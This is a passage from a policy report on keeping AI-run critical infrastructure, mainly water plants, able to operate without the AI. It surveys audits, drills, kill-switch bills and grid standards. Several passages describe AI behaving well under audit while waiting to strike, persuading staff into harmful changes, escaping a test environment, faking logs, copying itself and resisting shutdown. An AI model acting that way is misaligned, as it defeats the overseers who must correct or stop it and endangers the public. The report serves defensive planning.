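The *proof-of-control* proposal, written for chemical plants, is the closest to this scheme. A plant would have to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. It would define in advance the conditions for taking control from the AI, such as corrupted sensor data or commands that swing back and forth, and console operators could act on them without waiting for a distant AI team. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. The plant would also set a target time, such as 30 minutes, for reaching stable manual operation, and track how many staff had taken part in drills without the AI.

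The plan's weak point is that nobody outside the plant can refuse approval. The drills are watched only by the plant's own leaders, who also benefit from the AI. Seventy-two hours is long enough to involve every shift, but far too short if a supplier withdraws the AI for good.

The Carnegie Endowment's resilience agenda is mostly about timing. Pendleton and colleagues compare AI with the internet, and say utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. They want governments and companies to start applying established practices for making new technology resilient now, before reversing course becomes too expensive. Richmond's experience supports their argument. Staff there had spent decades working around a basement that could flood, and the engineers recommended protecting the critical electrical equipment that the original design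 had left below the water level.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, promotes a different tool, the fail-safe review. Its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes periodic examinations of a country's nuclear weapon systems to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The reviews cover safeguards such as coded locks, physical safety switches, and the rule that no one person can launch a weapon. A country can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone.

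NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for reviews that take AI into account. Past reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that people can test a technology adequately, but AI puts both assumptions in doubt. The article also questions what human control means if decision-makers depend on an AI's assessment of the situation. The town's separate turbidity meter addresses the same problem on a small scale.

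A review ends with recommendations, though, whereas withholding a certificate can keep a system out of service. Reviews can also be rare. The US review completed in 2024 was the first in more than 30 years, according to NTI, and a waterworks might replace its AI dozens of times in that period. The most useful part of a review to copy is having an outsider question the requirements themselves, because a certifier who only checks compliance might never do so.

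None of this helps if no qualified people are left to hire. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary, Price (2026) warns that training and careers in essential work could collapse if employers and governments assume that permanent automation is close. A reserve of critical workers would address a shortage that no single town can fix.

### Does the comparison with submarines hold?

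SUBSAFE works under conditions that an AI deployment may not share. At least five of them matter.

#### A narrow and known hazard

The Navy knows it is guarding against seawater coming in, but nobody can list all the failures to guard against in an AI. A requirement can't cover a failure that no one has imagined. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems built to handle statistical uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and with crises outside their training assumptions.

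But SUBSAFE covers flooding and the submarine's return to the surface, whatever caused the flooding. Like the monitors in runtime assurance, the town's requirements can cover outcomes, here too little water and unsafe water, rather than their causes.

"Unsafe" still covers much more than "flooded". The town's meters detect cloudiness and low chlorine but not, for instance, an overdose of fluoride. Operators can physically limit an overdose by filling a small tank with only one day's supply of fluoride, so that the AI can't add more than that. A waterworks has few enough hazards to manage with some effort. A hospital is much harder, because an AI that runs its scheduling could harm patients in hundreds of ways, many of which no meter would detect.

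#### Stable physics

Seawater exerts the same pressure on a hull at a given depth as it did in 1963, but the town's demand and raw water can change. If demand grows by 2% a year, it will be about 10% higher after five years. A five-hour recovery will then use 550 cubic metres instead of 500, which uses up the allowance for gauge errors even if the plant itself hasn't changed. A wildfire upstream could change the raw water in a week.

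This objection is the easiest to answer. The certificate can state the ranges of demand and water quality it assumes, and lapse when the plant's measurements fall outside them. The physics of the tank, valves and pumps doesn't change, so engineers only need to redo the calculation and repeat the tests that depend on it.

#### Nobody working against recovery

Unlike a flood, an attacker would look for the valve that the inspectors missed, and an AI might too. Even the foundry employee who falsified steel tests for the Navy wasn't trying to sink a submarine. A compromised AI that had learned the scheme's rules could hold the tank just above 550 cubic metres, behave perfectly during audits, and wait for a heatwave with a trainee on duty.

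According to the consultancy EY, an OpenAI agent has already escaped its restricted test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People are a threat too. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* reports that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can cope. The coalition is an industry group, but its report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, some from government.

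The best reply is that the scheme is already designed for the worst commands the AI can send. If the tank starts at 550 cubic metres on the hottest day the certificate covers, the recovery should succeed whether the AI failed by accident or chose that moment. Unlike SUBSAFE, nuclear weapons safety programs have always had to account for a disloyal insider, and the town could adopt their two-person rule for any change to the limits.

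That reply covers only the routes the engineers know about. If a tester spends a month trying to get past the lockout and fails, this shows only that this tester couldn't do it in a month. An AI could also work through people, for example by persuading a tired engineer to approve a harmful change. The comparison with submarines is weaker for this condition than for the other four. A certificate should list which attackers the testers imitated.

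#### An owner who can keep the ship in port

The Navy owns its submarines and can keep one in port until someone finds a missing weld record. A waterworks can't stop supplying water while its engineers look for missing records. It may also belong to a city, run on a supplier's model in a third company's data centre, and answer to a state regulator. The government's powers over AI are uncertain too. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. Even if they could, on-site backup power might keep the system running.

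The town can make its own pumps ignore the AI without switching the AI off or getting a court order. The AI is then kept out of service, like a Navy vessel held in port, while the plant keeps supplying water as it did before the AI was installed.

This works only while the plant can still run as it did before. Once a utility has retired its operators and removed the old controls, refusing the certificate means cutting off the water, and no official will do that. The utility therefore has to earn the certificate before it does either.

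Regulators can also apply pressure, but in Richmond they acted late. The state served the city with a notice of alleged violation in January 2025, after the crisis had begun, as Axios' *Richmond's water crisis was preventable, a new report finds* (2025) notes. A second notice in April required a corrective action plan, according to the Virginia Department of Health.

#### A design that changes slowly

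A submarine design lasts for decades, while an AI supplier may release several models a year. Under the Great Lakes board's criteria, a plant needs at least six months to demonstrate its automation. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and each replacement restarts the six-month period, the plant can never complete the demonstration.

Certifying the fallback instead of the AI avoids most of this. The town can also insist that the version stay fixed, though an old version may have publicly known security flaws.

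A fixed version doesn't solve the harder problem that AI systems, unlike the sea, are becoming a more capable threat as they get better at finding weaknesses in software. A lockout that withstood every attack last year might not withstand this year's, even if its code hasn't changed. The lockout and permission tests therefore need an expiry date, after which testers should repeat them with the strongest tools available. Better software attacks are much less of a threat to a switch that physically disconnects the AI's cable.

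### Why an unused fallback loses its funding

Even a convincing scheme needs funding every year, including good years when the fallback isn't used. The better the main system works, the fewer people use the fallback and the easier it is to call the fallback obsolete.

One example is Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that the US Coast Guard ran to help ships and aircraft find their position. By 2009, most users had switched to the satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS), and President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete. Congress allowed the shutdown on two conditions, set out in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). The Coast Guard had to certify that ending the signal wouldn't make navigation at sea less safe, and the Department of Homeland Security had to certify that the infrastructure wasn't needed as a backup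 for GPS. Both did so, and the shutdown began on 8 February 2010.

The official case for ending Loran-C had some merit. According to AVweb's *LORAN-C Phase-Out Starts Feb. 8*, only a small percentage of the population used the system, and the Coast Guard no longer considered it a prudent use of taxpayers' money. A backup signal is of little use to a ship without a receiver for it. The government also argued that it had never meant Loran-C to be a backup for GPS, as MarineLink's *CG to Terminate t Loran-C* reported.

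Critics replied that GPS is prone to interference and several government bodies had described Loran as a reliable backup. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) also called the expected saving of $190 million dubious because the figure left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

Congress soon had second thoughts, as the US government's own history, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, records:

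| Date | What Congress's laws did |
|---|---|
| October 2009 | Allowed the shutdown |
| October 2010 | Ordered a study of whether GPS needs a single domestic backup |
| December 2014 | Temporarily barred the government from dismantling the old infrastructure |
| December 2018 | Ordered a land-based backup for the time signals that GPS provides, if money is available |

The problem is that officials certified the backup as unneeded before Congress ordered the study of whether one was needed. A sensible rule for an AI's fallback would be that nobody may retire it until a replacement has its own certificate.

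Richmond made a similar saving on a smaller scale by running its plant on one power feed in winter, an arrangement called "winter mode". The City of Richmond later described this as relying on a single critical component. The plant now keeps both feeds on all year, according to WaterISAC's *After-Action Report from the City of Richmond’s Recent Water Crisis*.

### When a fallback pays

A certified fallback is worth its cost if:

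> AI failures per year × improvement in the fallback's success rate × cost of an outage > yearly cost of certification

Here "AI failure" means a failure that would leave the town without safe water unless the fallback works. Suppose certification costs the town $200,000 a year, including drills, tests, extra staff time and a share of the second tank. That is about $17 per resident.

Richmond's recovery spending gives a starting point for estimating the cost of an outage. The city expected to spend $5 million, according to The Richmonder's *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*. That is about $22 per resident and leaves out what residents and businesses lost. If five days without safe tap water cost each resident $40 a day, which is only a guess, an outage in the town would cost its 12,000 people $2.4 million. Adding $22 per resident for the utility's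 own expenses brings the total to about $2.7 million.

If certification raises the fallback's success rate to 95%, the result depends on how good the fallback was before:

| Fallback's success rate without certification | Loss avoided per AI failure | Certification pays if the AI fails at least once every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.6 million | 13 years |
| 50% | $1.2 million | 6 years |
| 80% | $0.4 million | 2 years |

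A town with a decent fallback and a very reliable AI might reasonably spend the money on something else, such as replacing old pipes. But if each outage also killed one person, and the town valued preventing a death at $10 million, the 13 years in the top row would become 60.

A utility that counts only its own expenses would save about $250,000 per AI failure, so certification would pay for itself only if the AI failed at least once every 15 months or so. Most of the loss falls on residents, who don't set the maintenance budget, which is probably why utilities tend to spend too little on recovery.

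The same bias affects how Richmond's repair bill looks. The state's engineers recommended improvements worth $63.9 million, almost 13 times what the city expected to spend on recovery. But at $40 per resident per day, this one crisis cost the city's residents about $46 million. The recommendations also cover the whole water system, including pump stations and storage tanks, whereas testing the batteries would have cost very little.

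The formula resembles one from American negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The Harvard JOLT Digest, an online law publication, notes that this is difficult to apply to AI, which fails opaquely and often at scale, rather than predictably like a mechanical tool. The town can't know whether its AI will fail every two years or every 20, but it can at least count the cost of certification as part of the price of the AI. If the AI saves $150,000 a year and certifying its fallback costs $200,000, the town is better off without the AI.

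### Refusing the AI control

Some operations won't be able to certify any fallback. They may have no simple controller, too few trained people, and no way to stop safely. The Navy doesn't let a submarine dive without a certificate, and the equivalent here is to let the AI advise but not control the operation.

Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* goes further, arguing that the military, state governments and key infrastructure companies should slow both the deployment of AI that displaces human skill and the retirement of mature stand-alone technology. Its main concern is cyberwar, in which an enemy would attack many digital systems at once.

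Delay can also lead to deaths, because the people and equipment that an AI would replace fail too. The engineers who studied Richmond listed increased manual operation among the poor conditions that staff had come to accept as normal, and one of their main recommendations was more automation. If an AI doses chemicals better than tired operators do, each year spent certifying it allows illnesses that it could have prevented.

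Suppose manual dosing makes ten people in the town ill each year, and an AI would cut this to four. But without a working fallback, a serious AI failure would make 3,000 people ill. The AI does more good than harm only if such failures happen less than once in 500 years, and nobody can show that about a new system. With a fallback that prevents 90% of the illness, the failures only need to be rarer than once in 50 years.

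If certification takes two years, the delay leads to 12 more cases of illness in the town. Across 500 similar towns it leads to 6,000, which is a serious argument against a slow or fussy process. But if all 500 towns use the same model, they might also have the same failure at the same time, with only uncertified fallbacks to rely on.

The town can recover part of the loss by letting the AI recommend doses during those two years, as the ENEOS plant did for six months. It can also start with automation that makes recovery easier. The engineers in Richmond wanted much of this kind of automation, such as generators that take over by themselves and filter valves that close when the power fails, neither of which needs an AI.

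Refusing an uncertified AI is hardest to defend when the alternative is worse. If a small town's last qualified operator retires and no one applies for the job, the town may have to choose between an AI without a proper fallback and water that nobody treats competently. It could accept the AI under a waiver with an end date, store extra water, and pay a neighbouring utility to keep someone on call.

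## What laws and official guidance require

If the town from the earlier examples let an AI run its waterworks, hardly any law would require it to prove that it could manage without the AI. A rule can require an operator to write a plan, to be able to stop the AI, to be able to continue without it, to test that ability, or to let an outsider check. Most binding rules require only a plan or an off switch, and most documents that go further are voluntary. Pendleton and colleagues likewise find that few guardrails have emerged for AI's most acute risks, which matter most in critical infrastructure.

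### A plan: Montana and the states that followed

Montana came close to requiring much more. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covered any critical infrastructure that an AI controlled in whole or in part. It would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The operator would also have needed a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, which it would have had to test and to review every year.

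These duties were a small part of a bill meant mainly to protect the right to own and use computers, software and AI. Under the act, the state may restrict that right only when demonstrably necessary for a compelling government interest. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), that is the hardest test a law can face in an American court.

Legislators removed the shutdown and fallback duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. What remains is a single paragraph, now in the Montana Code Annotated as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025). Ohio's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, resembles the weaker version:

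| Duty | Montana, as introduced | Montana, as enacted | Ohio, as a House committee approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take control back from the AI | Yes | No | No |
| Continue without the AI | Yes | No | No |
| Test the arrangements | Yes | No | No |
| Write a risk management policy | Yes, with no date | Yes, after deployment | Yes, before deployment or within a reasonable period after it |
| Follow a recognised AI framework | No | Consider one | Conform to one |

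Montana's act, as enacted, lets a utility give an AI control of its pumps before it starts writing the required policy, whereas the Navy requires evidence before a submarine dives. The act sets no deadline for finishing the policy, names no agency to review it, and contains no penalty for not having one.

A conscientious operator might still set up a fallback. One framework the policy can draw on, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends having ways to disengage or deactivate an AI that misbehaves, and contingency plans in case high-risk AI from outside suppliers fails. The operator must consider this advice but does not have to follow it.

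A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance with the act. A 2018 federal law already requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to write an emergency response plan. If that plan counts, a Montana town of 12,000 would have already complied without considering AI. A court might decide that the plan must address AI, but the act doesn't include that requirement explicitly.

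It is unclear which systems the act covers. It lists 22 categories of facilities, by MultiState's count, but the AI must also make a "consequential decision" or be a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define "consequential decision". In Colorado's 2024 AI act, the term refers to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. A coagulant dose affects everyone who drinks the water, but a utility could argue that setting one is a "narrow procedural task", which Montana exempts.

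The amendments may also make it harder for Montana to restore the stronger duties through regulation. The original bill listed the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling government interest. The version that the Montana Legislature passed replaced that example with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a state agency could still defend a rule that required a tested fallback, but it couldn't cite the original example.

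No other state appears to have enacted a similar duty. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* lists bills in Ohio and South Carolina that would require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. A New Hampshire bill did not become law and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that South Dakota considered a measure and that Idaho's did not get past committee. Ohio's drafters seem to have worked from Montana's text, since both refer to "ISO/IEC 4200", although the international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001.

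Even Barkley and Chinault, who campaign for right-to-compute laws, accept that states can require "human override mechanisms" where AI runs critical infrastructure. Montana's original duties would therefore be compatible with a right to compute. They applied to the facility's operator and did not restrict anyone else's use of computers.

### An ability to stop the AI

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can disregard or override its output, and can stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

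That safe state refers to the AI system and may not be safe for the plant. For example, an AI can halt cleanly and leave the pumps off. The Act comes closest to a fallback requirement in its rules on robustness, which allow but do not require providers to use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans.

The operator must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend the AI if it has reason to think the system has become dangerous. The Act can therefore require a waterworks to switch off its AI without requiring it to be able to supply water afterwards. A separate EU directive partly fills this gap by requiring operators that a government designates as critical to prepare to recover from incidents and resume their service. It doesn't set a test for running without AI.

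Lawyers may also argue over what counts as a safety component. The Act's definition covers any part whose failure endangers people, which would include an AI that doses chemicals. But the preamble describes parts that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, the rules might not apply to an AI that runs the whole plant, even though they cover the system that monitors its water pressure.

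For critical infrastructure, providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

#### Off switches in California and Congress

American off-switch proposals target the companies that develop the largest models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. A narrower California law from 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an off switch.

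The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a national version. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could later change these definitions.

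Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off individual users or all of them, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage, sabotaging its own shutdown, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

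*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes orders against systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text allows an order only after an incident has happened, but the incident doesn't have to be catastrophic. For example, an AI that pursued an unintended goal by disobeying its operator at a single power station could qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would decide what that means.

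Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill does specify who would use them, and it addresses what they would shut off with a list of possible measures. One measure, which matters a great deal to a waterworks, would require companies to be able to switch customers who rely on a model to a backup or an older model. This is close to the safe fallback proposal, but the department only has to consider it when writing its rules. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

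#### Cutting the power

If a company can't or won't switch off its AI, the government might try to cut the electricity. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University treat this as the last of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the business using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
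| Disconnect the AI and cancel its logins | The developer or a cloud company | The AI has logins that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | Somebody misses one of the connections |
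| Cut the grid supply | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The paper mainly addresses a moderately dangerous AI at a known site, since officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version, so can't shut it down.

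The main obstacle to cutting a rogue AI's power is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. There are physical obstacles too. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

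They conclude that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. They acknowledge that even cutting the power would not stop an AI that could move to other computers before people detected the move.

#### What the off switch leaves undone

Suppose the government does order a model off at 2 am, and the company obeys within a minute. The town's AI runs on that model, so the town's pumps stop. If the tank holds only 300 cubic metres because the AI had been saving energy, the town runs out of water at 5 am. Recovery takes four hours, including the hour staff need to notice the failure.

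The bill would require the company to notify users "to the extent practicable". If the notice were instant and someone read it immediately, it would save that hour and shorten the recovery to three hours, exactly as long as the tank lasts. If it went to an office inbox, it would save no time. The company would have fully complied in either case, and the government's audit would confirm only that the company had carried out the order.

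The order would also apply to every other plant using the model, so neighbouring utilities might need the same relief crews. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports similar worries about whether ordinary businesses could keep operating.

Many AI failures in a plant would not involve the off switch. The specialised controllers at Yokkaichi and Hwaseong probably cost far less than $100 million to develop, so the bill wouldn't cover them. If a large model gave the town one wrong dose but worked properly for everyone else, nobody in Washington would have a reason to switch it off.

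An off switch can still be worth having because it could protect people from an AI that is attacking them, including people who never chose to use that AI. But the better the switch works, the more suddenly a plant may lose its AI, so a law that creates such a switch makes fallbacks more necessary.

### An ability to continue without the AI

The most direct official advice on recovery paths is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners. It recommends that every process using AI have a failsafe that returns the process to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for leaving the AI, keep language models out of safety decisions, and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures. Before any of this, they should ask whether an established technology would do the job as well.

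The guidance advises operators negotiating contracts to keep control over when AI features are on or off, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. It also advises that staff practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

The guidance leaves out the numbers that a guarantee needs. It doesn't set a maximum time for switching to manual control or a minimum time for running without the AI, and its detailed advice on testing covers the AI rather than the fallback. A disclaimer at the end makes everything in it voluntary.

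#### CI Fortify

CISA launched the American programme CI Fortify on 5 May 2026 to prepare operators for cyberattacks during an international crisis. Operators should assume that their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the OT network. They should be able to isolate their vital systems and run them safely "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reported. They should also practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation, in case isolation fails.

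The programme follows an Australian model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The 72-hour run in the town's certification scheme would cover about 3% of that period.

More detailed advice followed on 28 July 2026, as CISA (2026) announced. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service. It then works out which customers can't go without that service and sets a target for them, such as a daily volume of water. Next it maps every connection to the vital systems, including cloud services and suppliers' remote access, and builds points where staff can cut the connections.

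In a hypothetical example of how to do this, an electricity company cuts off network access in stages. It blocks remote workers first, then office staff, then all links between office and plant networks, then the less important links to other utilities, and finally all remaining connections. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage so that it doesn't have to argue about it during a crisis.

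Much of the advice would serve equally well for leaving an AI:

- Plant systems often depend on office systems for logins, time signals or backups, and operators should remove those dependencies.
- Generators and backup batteries should not be controllable from less critical networks.
- Operators should test the isolation of all their vital systems, because a test of only some may not reveal every dependency.
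- The plan should also exist on paper, in a secure place.
- Other operators will be competing for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals.

A plant that can run in isolation can also run without a cloud-based AI, because isolation disconnects the AI. But if the AI runs on a server inside the plant, it may keep working throughout the isolation test, so passing would not show that the plant can run without it. To test whether the plant can run without both outside connections and the AI, an operator has to switch off the AI during the test.

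None of this guidance is legally binding. The July document often uses "must", but according to a note at the front, the word marks best practice, and operators should check their own legal obligations. The advice could still have legal consequences. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which sells services in this area, argues in *CISA's “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that operators will find the baseline hard to ignore after an incident, because regulators, insurers and courts may ask why they did not follow it.

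CISA has also begun to assess how well individual operators could run in isolation. Participation is voluntary, and the regional offices that do much of the work have lost many staff. The agency has approval to hire 329 people to fill critical vacancies, and its acting director said the regional teams were a high priority.

### A test and an outside audit

The North American power grid has the strongest binding rules of this kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, which have the force of law in the United States. They predate today's AI and contain little about it, but they require much of what a recovery path needs.

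One standard covers restarting the grid after a blackout. Each transmission operator must have a restoration plan approved by a regional coordinator. At least every five years, the operator must verify that the plan would work, using real events, simulations or tests. Control-room staff get restoration training every year and take part in the coordinator's drills. These duties are in addition to testing black start generators every three years.

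Another standard covers the loss of a control centre, which is much more like losing an AI. The operator must have a backup that doesn't depend on the main centre, and must be able to bring it fully into use within two hours. Every year, the operator must test the switch to the backup, record how long it takes, and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

NERC's regional organisations audit transmission operators about every three years, and a violation can cost an operator more than $1 million a day. Operators can't satisfy the auditors with a policy they have never tested.

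The standards would not catch every AI failure. A utility could run the same AI model in both control centres, which would then share every flaw in the model despite being independent of each other. The yearly test begins with a simulated loss that everybody knows about, so it doesn't show whether staff would notice a silent error. The test is also short, at two hours, and the hospital generators failed even though they had passed their monthly tests. Utilities can also verify their restoration plans using only simulations.

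These standards were once voluntary too. Congress passed a law making them enforceable in 2005, after the 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people. Similarly, the Navy created SUBSAFE only after losing a submarine. Today's guidance on AI might also become binding after a disaster, but legislators could copy the control-centre standard now. They would mainly need to replace "loss of the control centre" with "loss of the AI", add a test for silent errors, and require a longer run.

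### How the rules compare

"Test" in this table means a test of running without the AI or other main system, and "audit" means a check by someone outside the organisation.

| Rule | Legal force | Plan | Stop the AI | Continue without it | Test | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana Legislature, original bill | Never became law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Montana Legislature, act as passed | In force | Yes, after deployment | No | No | No | No |
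| Ohio General Assembly, bill | Proposed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Federal emergency plans for water systems | In force | Yes, but not for AI specifically | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Applies to these uses from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Backup plans optional | No | No |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes | Yes, by the developer | No | No | Yes, of the developer |
| U.S. Congress, AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | No | Yes, by the developer | Only something to consider | No | Yes, that the company obeyed an order |
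| AI guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes, for no stated time | Not specified | No |
| CI Fortify | Voluntary | Yes | Only if the AI is outside the isolated network | Yes, for weeks to months | Yes | Optional assessment |
| NERC grid standards | In force | Yes | No | Yes, for the loss of a control centre | Yes, every year | Yes |
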